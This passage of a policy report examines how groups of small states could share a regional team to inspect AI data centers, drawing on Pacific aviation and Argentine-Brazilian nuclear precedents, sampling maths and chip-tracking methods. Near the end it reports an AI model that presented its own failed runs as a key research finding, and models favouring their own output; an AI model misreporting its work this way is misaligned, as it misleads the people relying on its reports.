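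National scores are also hard to interpret for BAGASOO's members. Ghana scored about 90 percent in a 2019 ICAO review, far above any Pacific island state, but its own aviation authority could account for most of that. A gain in a country with very few inspectors, such as the Gambia or Sierra Leone, would be better evidence of BAGASOO's effect, if someone also recorded how much of the work BAGASOO had done.

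ICAO's assessments of the regional bodies may eventually provide better evidence. ICAO ran pilots with BAGASOO, PASO and a Central American agency before the pandemic. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under a revised programme, which covered the general organisation and airworthiness work of the East African Community's aviation agency. It may assess PASO in 2027. Each assessment produces a score for how far states can rely on the body to do delegated work. But assessment is voluntary and the programme recovers its costs from participants, so the poorest organisations may be the slowest to apply.

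### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Aviation inspectors from a regional pool help a government check private companies and public airports, whereas nuclear safeguards inspectors check whether the government itself is keeping its promises. Argentina and Brazil have shared this safeguards work since the early 1990s through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

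Argentina and Brazil had both developed ways to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at high enrichment, a bomb. Neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and parts of their programmes were outside international inspection. During the 1980s both returned to civilian rule, and their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear sites. In July 1991 the two governments signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, to use all their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and to create the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that they did.

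Each plant records the nuclear material it receives, processes and ships, and the national authority passes these records to ABACC. Inspectors then visit to check the records against the material on site. They count and weigh items, take measurements and samples, and examine the seals and cameras used to monitor the material between visits. Brazilians inspect the plants in Argentina, and Argentines inspect those in Brazil.

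The 1991 agreement between Argentina and Brazil sets out how ABACC, their joint nuclear safeguards agency, chooses its inspectors. Each government proposes qualified people, and a commission with two members from each country draws up the list. ABACC's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro picks inspectors from the list for each mission and must send Brazilians to Argentina and Argentines to Brazil. The list has roughly a hundred names, about half from each country. Most of the inspectors work for nuclear organisations at home for the rest of the year, but they answer only to ABACC while on a mission.

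ABACC keeps its costs low by borrowing inspectors from their regular employers. Argentina and Brazil pay equal shares of a budget of a few million dollars a year, which covers a small permanent staff, travel and equipment. The budget understates the full cost because the employers keep paying the inspectors' salaries and have to manage without them during missions. A nuclear agency with hundreds of specialists can spare a few for a week, but a ministry with only one would have to close the office while that person was away.

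In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil and ABACC signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global nuclear inspectorate, which took effect in 1994. The IAEA and ABACC coordinate their inspections and share some equipment, but the IAEA must reach its own conclusions. Otherwise, other countries would have to trust that two friendly neighbours were not covering for each other. The IAEA also gets help from inspectors who know the region's nuclear plants and languages.

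The arrangement has lasted more than thirty years, through changes of government and several economic crises, and neither side has publicly accused the other of diverting material. It is harder to say how much of the trust between them ABACC created. The agency was partly a result of better relations, since the two presidents had opened sensitive sites to each other before it existed, but it then gave both countries a routine way to confirm those relations.

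ABACC is a limited precedent for small states because Argentina and Brazil already had reactors, enrichment plants and experienced nuclear scientists when they set it up. They needed assurance about each other, and exchanging inspectors provided it. PASO's members lack inspectors, so an exchange between Tuvalu and Nauru would not give either country a flight operations specialist. A group of small states could still adopt ABACC's rule that nobody inspects their own country, but it would have to hire many of its specialists from outside, as PASO does.

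The exchange between Argentina and Brazil also works because each has plants that the other wants to see. If only one country in a group of small states had a large data center, it would open its site to neighbours with nothing comparable to show in return.

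## Legal authority, confidentiality and trust in a regional team's findings

No regional team for checking data centers exists, so this example draws mainly on aviation rules and published proposals. Suppose six small states set up such a team, and one of its inspectors asks to enter a data center. Although all six governments recognise the inspector's credentials, the company that owns the building doesn't have to let the inspector in, because the regional agreement binds only the governments that joined it.

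### What the inspector needs at each step

In many countries, including most former British colonies, a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal duties at home until parliament passes a law. Vanuatu's *Pacific Islands Civil Aviation Treaty (Ratification) Act* (2005) consists of two sentences and a copy of the treaty that established PASO. The treaty has rules for governments, inspectors and PASO, but no penalty for an airport manager who keeps an inspector out, so any penalty has to come from national aviation law.

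The Pacific treaty avoids part of this problem by giving inspectors national powers. Each member authorises the inspectors who work for it, and during that work they count as officers of its aviation authority, with rights at least as good as those of local staff. A PASO inspector in Tonga can go wherever a Tongan aviation officer can, but no further. A state with no inspection law for data centers would have no equivalent powers to give inspectors.

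| Step | What a regional agreement can supply | What national law has to supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entering the site | A list of approved inspectors and the host state's promise of access | A power of entry that binds the operator |
| Seeing records | A common format for declarations | A duty to keep records and show them, whatever the operator has promised its customers |
| Taking evidence | Rules for copying, sealing and custody | A power to copy or remove material, and court rules that admit it |
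| Acting on a refusal | A duty to tell the other members | Warrants, police help, fines and suspension of licences |

Many data centers rent their machines to customers, so the logs an inspector wants may belong to a tenant in another country and be hard to obtain. The law could require operators to put an inspection clause in every lease.

The law also has to deal with delay, because a warrant may take days and someone inside can delete a log in minutes. Parliament could make it an offence to delete or move anything once an inspector has asked to enter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states could also treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, and presume that it hides a more serious one. The inspector would then not have to prove what the refusal concealed. A firm may have an honest reason to refuse, such as doubts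 about an inspector's identity, so it would need a quick way to put its case.

If the ministry won't send the police, the inspector can only go home and report the refusal. The host state has then broken its promise to the other members, and the governments have to settle the matter among themselves.

Large states also need national laws that require private companies to cooperate with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which states would give inspectors timely access to data centers, transport hubs and records. As a precedent for binding private companies, it cites the 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trinidad and Tobago, which still has no such law, has to rely much more on its companies' goodwill.

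### Three levels of delegation

States also have to choose how much of the work to delegate. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS) Concept of Operations* (2018) sorts the tasks a state can delegate into three levels. ICAO wrote the document for a voluntary scheme to assess regional bodies. It has since dropped the scheme but still uses the levels in its plans for the Pacific.

| Level | In aviation | At a data center |
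| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Advice | Draft laws and checklists, coordinate a pool of experts | Write a model law on declaring chips, advise the national official during a visit |
| 2. Operational help | Train inspectors, carry out inspections, recommend corrections, with no power to enforce them | Count the chips, compare them with the declaration, report any mismatch |
| 3. Certification | Issue, amend and revoke licences, put regulations into effect | License the site, suspend the licence if the operator breaks the rules |

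Suppose an operator has declared 4,000 chips but actually has 4,600. At Level 1, a national official counts the chips with a regional adviser's help. At Level 2, the regional team counts the chips and reports the extra 600, and the ministry decides whether to fine the operator or accept its explanation. At Level 3, the team itself could suspend the site's licence, and the minister might hear about it at the same time as the operator.

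Level 2 seems the best fit for most small states, because they have officials who can sign a letter afterwards but too few people who can do the count. But ICAO expects a state that keeps the final decision to also have someone who can review the inspectors' report. In 2018, it listed states' lack of staff to supervise a regional body among the serious risks, because this could lead to wrongly issued certificates. In a one-person office, the reviewer may read only the summary. The team could at least set out its count so that a non-specialist can follow it.

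Under Level 3, the ministry would no longer make that decision. The six Eastern Caribbean states that share an aviation authority have accepted something close to this. Data centers would be harder, because one site might be the country's largest foreign investment, and few cabinets would let a body run jointly with their neighbours close it.

### How the Pacific treaty stalled

PASO's inspectors already do what looks like Level 2 work, but ICAO still describes even Level 1 as a status the office has to reach formally. In most Pacific island states, the main aviation law doesn't yet allow the government to delegate some oversight tasks. These laws also don't protect people who perform delegated tasks from being sued, even though the 2005 treaty promises PASO's inspectors that protection.

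Ministers from 17 Pacific governments unanimously endorsed the revised treaty in June 2022, according to PASO's *Pacific Aviation Ministers endorse revising the Pacific’s civil aviation treaty* (2022). They hoped the changes would attract countries beyond the ten existing members. In November 2024, ICAO (2024) reported that not all members had ratified the new text, and planned a ratification workshop for 2025. The treaty was on the ministers' agenda again in May 2026, according to PASO's *Tuvalu Hosts Successful 4th Regional Aviation Ministers Meeting (RAMM4) Virtually* (2026).

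By September 2026 the amended treaty didn't have the ratifications it needed. ICAO noted only that Nauru and Tuvalu had signed. Under the original treaty, amendments take effect thirty days after two thirds of the parties, or seven of the ten, have accepted them. If that rule applies here, at least five more parties have to accept the amendments. ICAO's target is the end of 2027, five and a half years after the ministers agreed.

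ICAO doesn't explain why each country has delayed. Its budget for this step is zero, so cost is not an obvious reason. A likely reason is that waiting disrupts nothing, since the 2005 treaty remains in force, members order inspections through service agreements, and planes keep flying. ICAO argues that service agreements are no substitute for the treaty, because without binding duties each government moves at its own pace.

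Reforming national laws will take even longer. ICAO allows until mid-2029 for the reforms that would let governments delegate properly, and it rates the risk of delay as high because drafting, consultation and approval take time. It lists only one step as finished, a workshop in December 2025.

The original treaty was slow too, taking seven years from the ministers' decision to its entry into force. ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2011) describes a quicker route through an existing regional agreement. West African governments attached the agreement for their shared aviation body to an older one, and the new agreement took effect as soon as ministers signed it. A similar agreement within the Caribbean Community took effect once four states had signed.

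States that wanted an AI team could save years this way, but each would still need its own parliament to pass a law creating a power of entry. They could let the team start work in the first two countries to pass the law, so that the slowest member doesn't hold up the rest.

### Who answers for a missed violation

Resolution 1540 places its duties on states, so regional organisations have worked on it without direct jurisdiction. Some did not want this role. Shirazyan reports an argument that the Security Council should take responsibility for the resolution itself, because it had imposed it under its own binding powers. The Caribbean coordinator needed only an invitation to compare laws and run courses, but an inspector who may be refused entry needs more authority than an invitation provides.

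The Pacific aviation treaty gives inspectors more authority but leaves responsibility with the state, as Resolution 1540 does. As ICAO explains in its manual, a state can delegate functions but not responsibilities.

If a regional AI team worked on the same basis and missed 2,000 undeclared chips, the host state would have to answer to other countries, which would have little reason to care whether the operator hid the chips well or the inspectors counted badly. The state could prosecute an operator that lied, but it might have no claim against the team, since the Pacific treaty has no rule on compensating a member that relied on a poor inspection. An agreement on AI would need such a rule, or governments could end up paying for the mistakes of inspectors they didn't choose.

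The ministry might also do nothing after the team finds the chips. Pacific governments have promised to act on PASO's reports, but the treaty requires PASO to send a report only to the government that asked for it. The other members hear about unsafe incidents and trends through the office's governing council. That is reasonable when an airport has a broken fire engine, but the same rule would let a host state hide a bad result from countries to which it had made a promise about AI. The agreement could give the host thirty days to comment and then require the team to send its finding to every member.

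### Trade secrets

Honest operators also have reason to be wary of inspectors. A data center may hold customers' files, training code and the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough hardware can run the model, and the copy may fit on a few portable drives.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets detailed rules for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 computing operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform the lower number in about a week. Before a run starts, inspectors would have supervised access to all the code and data, and a log would record what they open. They could not take data or storage devices off the site. The host state would have to give the treaty's technical body copies of the model on request, and that body would share information about declared runs with the United States and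 China. An operator that accepts supervised access might still object to handing over copies of its model.

Baker and colleagues look for ways to check an operator's claims without revealing the operator's secrets to inspectors. Both sides would examine and physically secure a small group of computers, which would analyse the sensitive data and reveal only whether it matched the claims. Much of the technology has yet to be built or tested under attack. Staff interviews and whistleblower programmes need less preparation, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. For now, secrecy would depend mostly on choosing trustworthy inspectors and limiting what they can carry away.

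Six governments could each vet every inspector, but it would be faster for them all to accept one clearance. If any member can issue that clearance, confidentiality depends on the least careful government's vetting. Some small states have no vetting service of their own and would have to use a larger partner's. The operator's home government may also want a say in who is cleared, especially if it controls exports of the hardware.

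PASO relies on freelance inspectors. If an AI verification team did the same, a specialist could inspect one company in March and work for its competitor in June. The team could impose a waiting period, but it would probably have to pay specialists for the months when they turned down other work.

A leak also raises the question of who pays. The Pacific treaty gives inspectors an indemnity, so governments cover the costs if someone sues them over the proper performance of their duties. Immunity is stronger because it stops the court from hearing the case. If a valuable AI model leaked, the damages could exceed a small state's annual tax revenue, so its indemnity might not reassure the inspector or the company. Full immunity would protect the inspector but leave the company with no remedy. It could also complicate a prosecution, because the regional body might have to waive the immunity before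 the inspector could testify.

A workable compromise might protect inspectors who make honest mistakes but not those who sell secrets, and compensate companies up to a fixed limit from a common insurance fund.

### One regional body or several national ones

A company with sites in four member states would probably prefer a single regional body, because the company could explain its systems once and prepare for one checklist, and fewer people would see its secrets. ICAO expects aviation companies to make similar savings when Pacific states accept one another's checks. But one office would hold notes on every site in the region, which would make it a more attractive target for thieves.

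A company with only one site would gain less. With Level 2 delegation it would have to deal with both the regional team and the national ministry. The arrangement would be easier to accept if the ministry received only the team's findings and the underlying records stayed on site.

Some companies may prefer national regulators because they are easier to satisfy. One official without technical training is less likely than a team of specialists to notice a false declaration, and a company can threaten to move to a neighbouring country if the rules become too strict. Common rules would weaken that threat within the region, though the company could still move to another region. Nobody appears to have surveyed companies about this, so this account of their preferences is a guess based on their incentives.

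### Can neighbours inspect each other fairly?

Shirazyan counts closeness to member governments among the strengths of regional organisations. Governments join them voluntarily, see their policies as less of an outside imposition, and benefit from their local knowledge. This closeness helps a coordinator persuade ministers to pass a law, but it can make an inspector's findings less believable.

Neighbours may overlook a violation because they expect the same favour later. They may also depend on the same investor. If one company runs data centers in three of a team's six member states and the other three hope to attract it, all six have a reason to keep it happy. Where neighbours distrust each other, the host state may dismiss an accurate finding as spite.

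In its manual, ICAO recommends that a regional body's technical staff take no instructions from anyone outside it, and that governments keep political pressure out of inspections. To save money, it also suggests that inspectors could remain employees of their own governments and work for the region only when needed. These recommendations conflict, because an inspector on loan returns to a ministry that may have wanted a different result. The nuclear agency shared by Argentina and Brazil also borrows its inspectors, but each country has a strong interest in detecting violations by the other.

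Control of the budget also matters. PASO's members appoint its general manager and approve its spending. This control is a minor problem when the office checks an airline for a government that asked for help, but a serious one if the government itself has something to hide.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teams of mixed nationality | Bias for or against the host state | More travel and vetting, less use of local experts |
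| Outside observers | Neighbours who depend on the same investor | More people who see secrets, possible pressure from the observer's government |
| Repeat checks by an international inspectorate | Bias of any kind, and honest mistakes | A second visit for the operator, and a global body that doesn't yet exist |

Mixed teams are probably the cheapest of these, but they don't help when every nationality on the team has the same reason to be lenient with the operator. In that case, someone from outside the region is more useful. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives outsiders a veto, since American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Neighbours would find it hard to hide a violation from them, but either power could hold up a project in a small state for reasons of its own. An observer who can attach a dissent to the team's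 report, but can't block anything, would carry less risk.

An international inspectorate could repeat a few of the regional team's visits, choosing the sites at random after the team had filed its reports so that the team never knew which counts would be redone. The second visit would have to follow within days, or the operator could attribute any difference to a delivery of new chips. Until such a body exists, two regional teams could check samples of each other's work. A Caribbean team and a Pacific one would have few favours to offer each other in return for leniency, though the flights would be expensive and both might still depend on the same few technology companies.

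## Which data center checks a regional team could do

The checks inspectors can do at a data center depend on what the operator has declared. If it has declared a site's address, size and power supply, satellite images can largely confirm that the site exists. If it has also declared that the site holds 4,000 chips of a particular model, an inspector usually has to go inside to confirm this, which requires legal access. To confirm a claim that the chips do only permitted work, inspectors have to find out what software the chips ran, perhaps weeks earlier, and for that they need help from companies and governments outside the region.

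Two recent proposals rate how ready such checks are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that could be in use within about a year, and is written mainly for the American officials who enforce limits on chip exports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for use in national regulation and treaties. Neither was written for a group of small states, so the last column of this table is inferred from the skills and access that each check needs.

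| Check | Input | Result | Skill needed | Readiness | Best placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records | Invoices, customs papers, electricity bills | Whether the declaration agrees with other people's records | Customs work, accounting | Usable now, weak against forgery | National staff, with a regional analyst |
| Satellite images | Commercial or free images | Whether the site exists, and its rough size | Image analysis | Usable now for large sites | Regional team |
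| Building design | Floor plans, power and cooling equipment | The most chips the site could run | Electrical and mechanical engineering | Usable now | National engineers, with a regional checklist |
| Chip count | List of serial numbers, access to the racks | Whether sampled chips match the list | Server hardware | Usable now, but labour-intensive | Regional team |
| Seals and cameras | Seal numbers, footage | Whether chips have moved since the last visit | Surveillance equipment, careful record-keeping | Basic versions now, stronger ones in development | Regional team, with national staff on call |
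| Workload evidence | Logs, code, measurements, repeated runs | Whether the chips did the declared work | AI engineering, chip security | Mostly still in research | International inspectorate, with chip makers |

### Records and satellite images

A declaration first has to define the site's boundary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, using 10 kilometres as a rule of thumb for how close they must be. Without such a rule, an operator could declare one building and put more chips in another nearby.

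The cheapest check compares the declaration with records that other people keep. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing randomly chosen chips to the data center through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because smugglers can forge documents or hide behind obscure companies. A chip may also pass from its designer to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller, and a small state has no power over most of these firms.

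A small state controls its own ports, so its customs officers are well placed to check incoming shipments for AI chips, provided they have been trained to recognise the servers that contain them. A regional analyst could compare their import figures with neighbours' export records, much as chemical weapons officials follow up mismatched trade figures.

A regional team could also use published estimates of chip imports for comparison. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, so one big shipment could stand out in a small state's trade figures, unless that state re-exports a lot of electronics.

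Electricity bills give a rough idea of how many chips are running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly one kilowatt each. An operator with 4,000 H100s should use about 4 megawatts at full load, and one that had secretly installed another 600 would use about 4.6. The power company would notice a site that drew twice the declared amount, but it could easily miss the extra 600 chips because operators rarely keep every chip at full load.

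The chip model matters too. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a Nebraska site, estimates that 237 megawatts of equipment there provide as much computing power as 199,000 H100s. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 395 megawatts to provide the equivalent of 904,000 H100s. Each megawatt would then provide about 2.7 times as much computing power, so an inspector who knew the power supply but not the chip model could badly misjudge the site's computing power.

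Analysts can use satellite images to check whether the site looks as the operator describes it, and they don't need the operator's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can often pick out the main hall, substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and coarser ones are free.

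Images are useful for checking claims about construction. In April 2025 the developer of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only around August. The developer may have meant something else by the phrase, but an inspector who had seen the image would have known to ask what it meant.

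Estimates of capacity are much rougher. Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, to estimate its power supply at about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300. With the same relative error, an estimate for a 10-megawatt site would be about 7 to 17 megawatts.

Checking satellite images would suit a regional team because one analyst could cover every declared site in the region. But many small states' data centers may be too small for this method. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, and the Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

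Finding an undeclared site is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites and had traced about 78 percent of the chips to an owner. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s use roughly 16 kilowatts and could fit in the back room of an office. Satellites would not find them, so the team would depend on customs records, tips from staff and the local power company.

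### What the building could hold

An engineer can work out the most chips a building could run. Data centers keep their servers in rows of tall frames called racks. The Federation of American Scientists points out that images taken during construction may show how many rows a hall will have. Once inside, an engineer can check the building against its floor plan, including for unlisted rooms, and read the ratings on the transformers and cooling units.

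The Ajman developer announced 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. At about a kilowatt per chip, each hall could run roughly 5,000 H100s. It would be plausible for an operator to declare 4,000 H100s in one hall, but if it declared 12,000, either the declaration or the announced power capacity would be wrong.

This check gives only an upper limit, since the operator may leave half the hall empty. The limit rises when the operator adds cooling or installs more efficient chips, so inspectors have to repeat the work after a major refit. Most of the work is ordinary engineering, and a small state's power company or building inspectorate may already employ someone who could do much of it with a checklist from the regional team.

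Avellar and Grunewald would have operators submit a floor layout or rack map before a visit. Inspectors can check the building to see whether it is complete. They need to know this before they count anything, because they can't sample a room they don't know about.

### Counting a sample of racks

Inspectors can confirm the declared chips by comparing serial numbers in the racks with a list that someone has to maintain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a registry of each AI chip's owner and location, which they think is feasible in under a year. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, could be enough to start one. Without a registry, inspectors would have to use export records, which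 show how many chips a customer has received but not how many it still has.

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective but expensive. Checking a random sample saves time, and Belfield suggests it as a way to protect trade secrets.

Suppose a share *f* of the racks is wrong, meaning that their contents don't match the list. A rack chosen at random then has a probability of 1 − *f* of being right. If inspectors check *n* racks, the probability that all of them are right is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one wrong rack is therefore about

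1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Inspectors need to check 59 racks for a 95 percent chance of catching a site where 5 percent of the racks are wrong, and 299 if only 1 percent are wrong. Dividing 3 by the fraction of wrong racks gives nearly the same answers, 60 and 300, and is easier to do on site.

The formula ignores the size of the site, so it overstates the number of checks a small one needs. A hall with 200 racks, for example, has fewer racks than the 299 checks. Inspectors who never check the same rack twice would need 155 checks there if two racks were wrong, and 51 if ten were.

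What inspectors can detect also depends on where they draw the sample. If they pick serial numbers from the registry and ask to see those chips, they can discover that some are missing, but they won't discover undeclared ones. To find those, they have to pick racks on the floor and look up their contents in the registry. At the site with 4,600 chips instead of the declared 4,000, about 13 percent of the chips would be undeclared. If the operator had put them in separate racks, checking 22 racks at random would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those racks.

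These figures assume that inspectors choose the racks themselves, with each rack equally likely to be picked, and that the operator can't swap equipment during the visit. A site that passes 59 checks may still have a few wrong racks, but if 5 percent had been wrong, inspectors would probably have found one.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every wrong rack they check. If they notice only half, they need 119 checks to catch the 5 percent case, about twice as many.

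Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummies with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who only read the stickers would have passed every dummy, so 299 checks would have been no better than one.

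Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether equipment works, check the labels for tampering, and verify the identity of the company's representatives against a list sent in advance. These checks take someone who handles servers regularly. A regional inspector who moves from site to site could stay in practice, whereas a national official might see one data center a year. Of all the checks, the chip count is probably where a regional team could best supply what small states lack.

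The specialist wouldn't always have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald rate live video tours directed by an auditor as only moderately effective, because an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the video. PASO's remote aviation inspections suggest a way to reduce that risk. A national official could hold the camera and open the cabinets while a specialist in another country chose the racks. This would make it much harder for the operator to fake the room, though it could still fill the cabinets with dummies.

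### Keeping track of chips between visits

An operator could pass a chip count and ship the chips abroad the next day. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest controls at the edge of the site and cameras trained on the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven included on-site inspectors and five included tamper-proof cameras.

Ordinary cameras and numbered seals are available now. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a fuller system of surveillance, seals and tamper-evident packaging would take one to five years.

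Seals are awkward to use in data centers because technicians have to replace failed parts, and each repair could break a seal. A regional inspector can't fly in every time, but a national official could watch the repair, fit a new seal and record its number. The regional team would train the official, maintain the cameras and review the records. The official would need to be reliable and available at short notice but would not need to understand the chips.

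Chips could also help prove their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the time the chip takes to answer limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as potentially highly effective and think it could be ready within about a year. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

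Scher and Thiergart were more cautious in 2024 and expected a secure version to take at least two years. They were thinking of a government that could extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to answer from somewhere else. Both views may be right, since a method can be good enough against smugglers but not yet against a major power.

Precision is also a problem for small neighbouring states. Moving a chip 50 kilometres changes the round trip at light speed by at most a third of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays can hide. The method could show that a chip had not gone to another continent, but perhaps not which of two islands it was on. The method would also need the chip maker's cooperation, so a region could host one of the servers but could not run the system alone.

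Avellar and Grunewald also suggest randomly ordering an operator to send back a particular chip at short notice. The idea is new, but they rate it highly effective, presumably because an operator that had smuggled the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. A regional team could issue the order and have a laboratory examine the chip.

### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect count of the chips doesn't show how they are used. The same hardware can train a new model, answer a chatbot's users or simulate the weather, and the operator can switch between these jobs without any physical change. The customer may be on another continent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much.

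Outside measurements help a little. Large training runs use a lot of power for long periods, but according to Ansari, power use alone can't distinguish them from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. Software that also uses measurements such as network traffic has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator that disguises its work.

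Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its chips were too busy with permitted work to have done anything else. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so a prohibited run needs at least 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 4,000 H100s has 2.88 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a prohibited run that month, the operator would have to account for more than 90 percent of its chips' time, or more than 99 percent to rule out a run spread over a year.

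An operator's logs can be consistent but false, so inspectors need a way to check them. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning some of the declared jobs to see whether they ran as stated. This would require a data center that both sides trust with the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such reruns.

Inspectors would depend on chip makers, data center operators and major powers for much of what they need. Chip makers build secret keys into their chips and sign the software that controls them, so inspectors who want a trustworthy record from the chip itself need the maker's help. Operators hold the logs and the code. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept data passing between chips, but installing them would require the operator's cooperation, and engineers still have to work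 out how to analyse the data. Major powers' intelligence agencies might know about a hidden project, but they would be reluctant to share their sources with a team from six small countries.

The most useful tools are the furthest from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. An international inspectorate backed by the countries that design and make the chips could press companies to build such tools, but a small region has too few customers to do so.

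A regional team could still do some of the physical work. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, would have fast links inside it and only slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from a chatbot's users but not the much larger amount of data that chips normally exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

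Ansari is more doubtful about such limits, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters by linking computers on different continents. Checking cables would therefore make a large secret run slower and harder, but might not prevent it.

Regional inspectors could also interview staff, perhaps in their own language, and collect sealed copies of logs for international experts to examine. These experts would still have to decide whether the work was permitted.

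### How far AI tools ease the shortage

AI can already do part of the desk work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Two of Anthropic's Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a contractor, but all six models fell short on every task of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

For a state with no data center analyst, contractor-level work would be a big improvement. Epoch estimates sites from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centers, so the result is most relevant to checking whether a site exists as declared and roughly how much it could hold. It doesn't show that a model could spot a dummy server or work out what a real one had been computing.

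In an earlier round of the tests, the two best models scored 65 percent on average, and one of their mistakes shows why someone still has to check the results. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that made a similar mistake with shipping records could treat a missing page as a missing chip, and a government might accuse an honest operator. Asking the model to review its own report would be a poor safeguard, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

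The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis, and matching serial numbers with invoices and customs entries is one such task. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the document review they propose. One regional analyst might then handle paperwork that would otherwise take several people, and use the time saved to look into the mismatches. Inspectors would still have to travel to the site, open the racks and test the machines.

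Confidentiality limits which models a team can use. The strongest ones run on the computers of large technology companies, which may be customers or competitors of the operator under inspection. A team could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, so that the operator's files never leave the office. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model performed about as well on cybersecurity as the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier. That lag probably wouldn't matter for matching invoices.

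## How many inspectors a shared team would need, and the alternatives

Six small states might need 30 inspectors between them if each checked its own data centers, but only five if they shared a team. Most of the difference comes from rounding up. A state that needs a ninth of an electrical engineer's time has to employ a full-time engineer with little to do, or go without one. These figures use assumed workloads because no regional AI team exists to supply real ones.

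### Rounding up once

Suppose the inspections require five disciplines: trade records, building engineering, server hardware, seals and cameras, and AI software. Each state needs 20 inspector-days a year in each discipline, including preparation and reports. An inspector has about 180 days a year for this work after leave, public holidays, training and office duties.

A state acting alone rounds its 20 days up to a whole post in every discipline. A pool adds together the days its members need, allows for travel, and then rounds up once per discipline. With *S* states, *D* disciplines, *d* inspector-days per state in each discipline, *W* working days per inspector and a travel allowance *t*, the totals are:

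Separate posts = *S* × *D* × ⌈*d* / *W*⌉

Pooled posts = *D* × ⌈*S* × *d* × (1 + *t*) / *W*⌉

The brackets mean "round up to the next whole number". For a single state, 20/180 rounds up to 1, so six states that each staff five disciplines separately need 6 × 5 × 1 = 30 posts. If they pool, the six states together need 120 days in each discipline, or 180 with 50 percent added for travel. One inspector per discipline can just cover that, so the region needs five inspectors.

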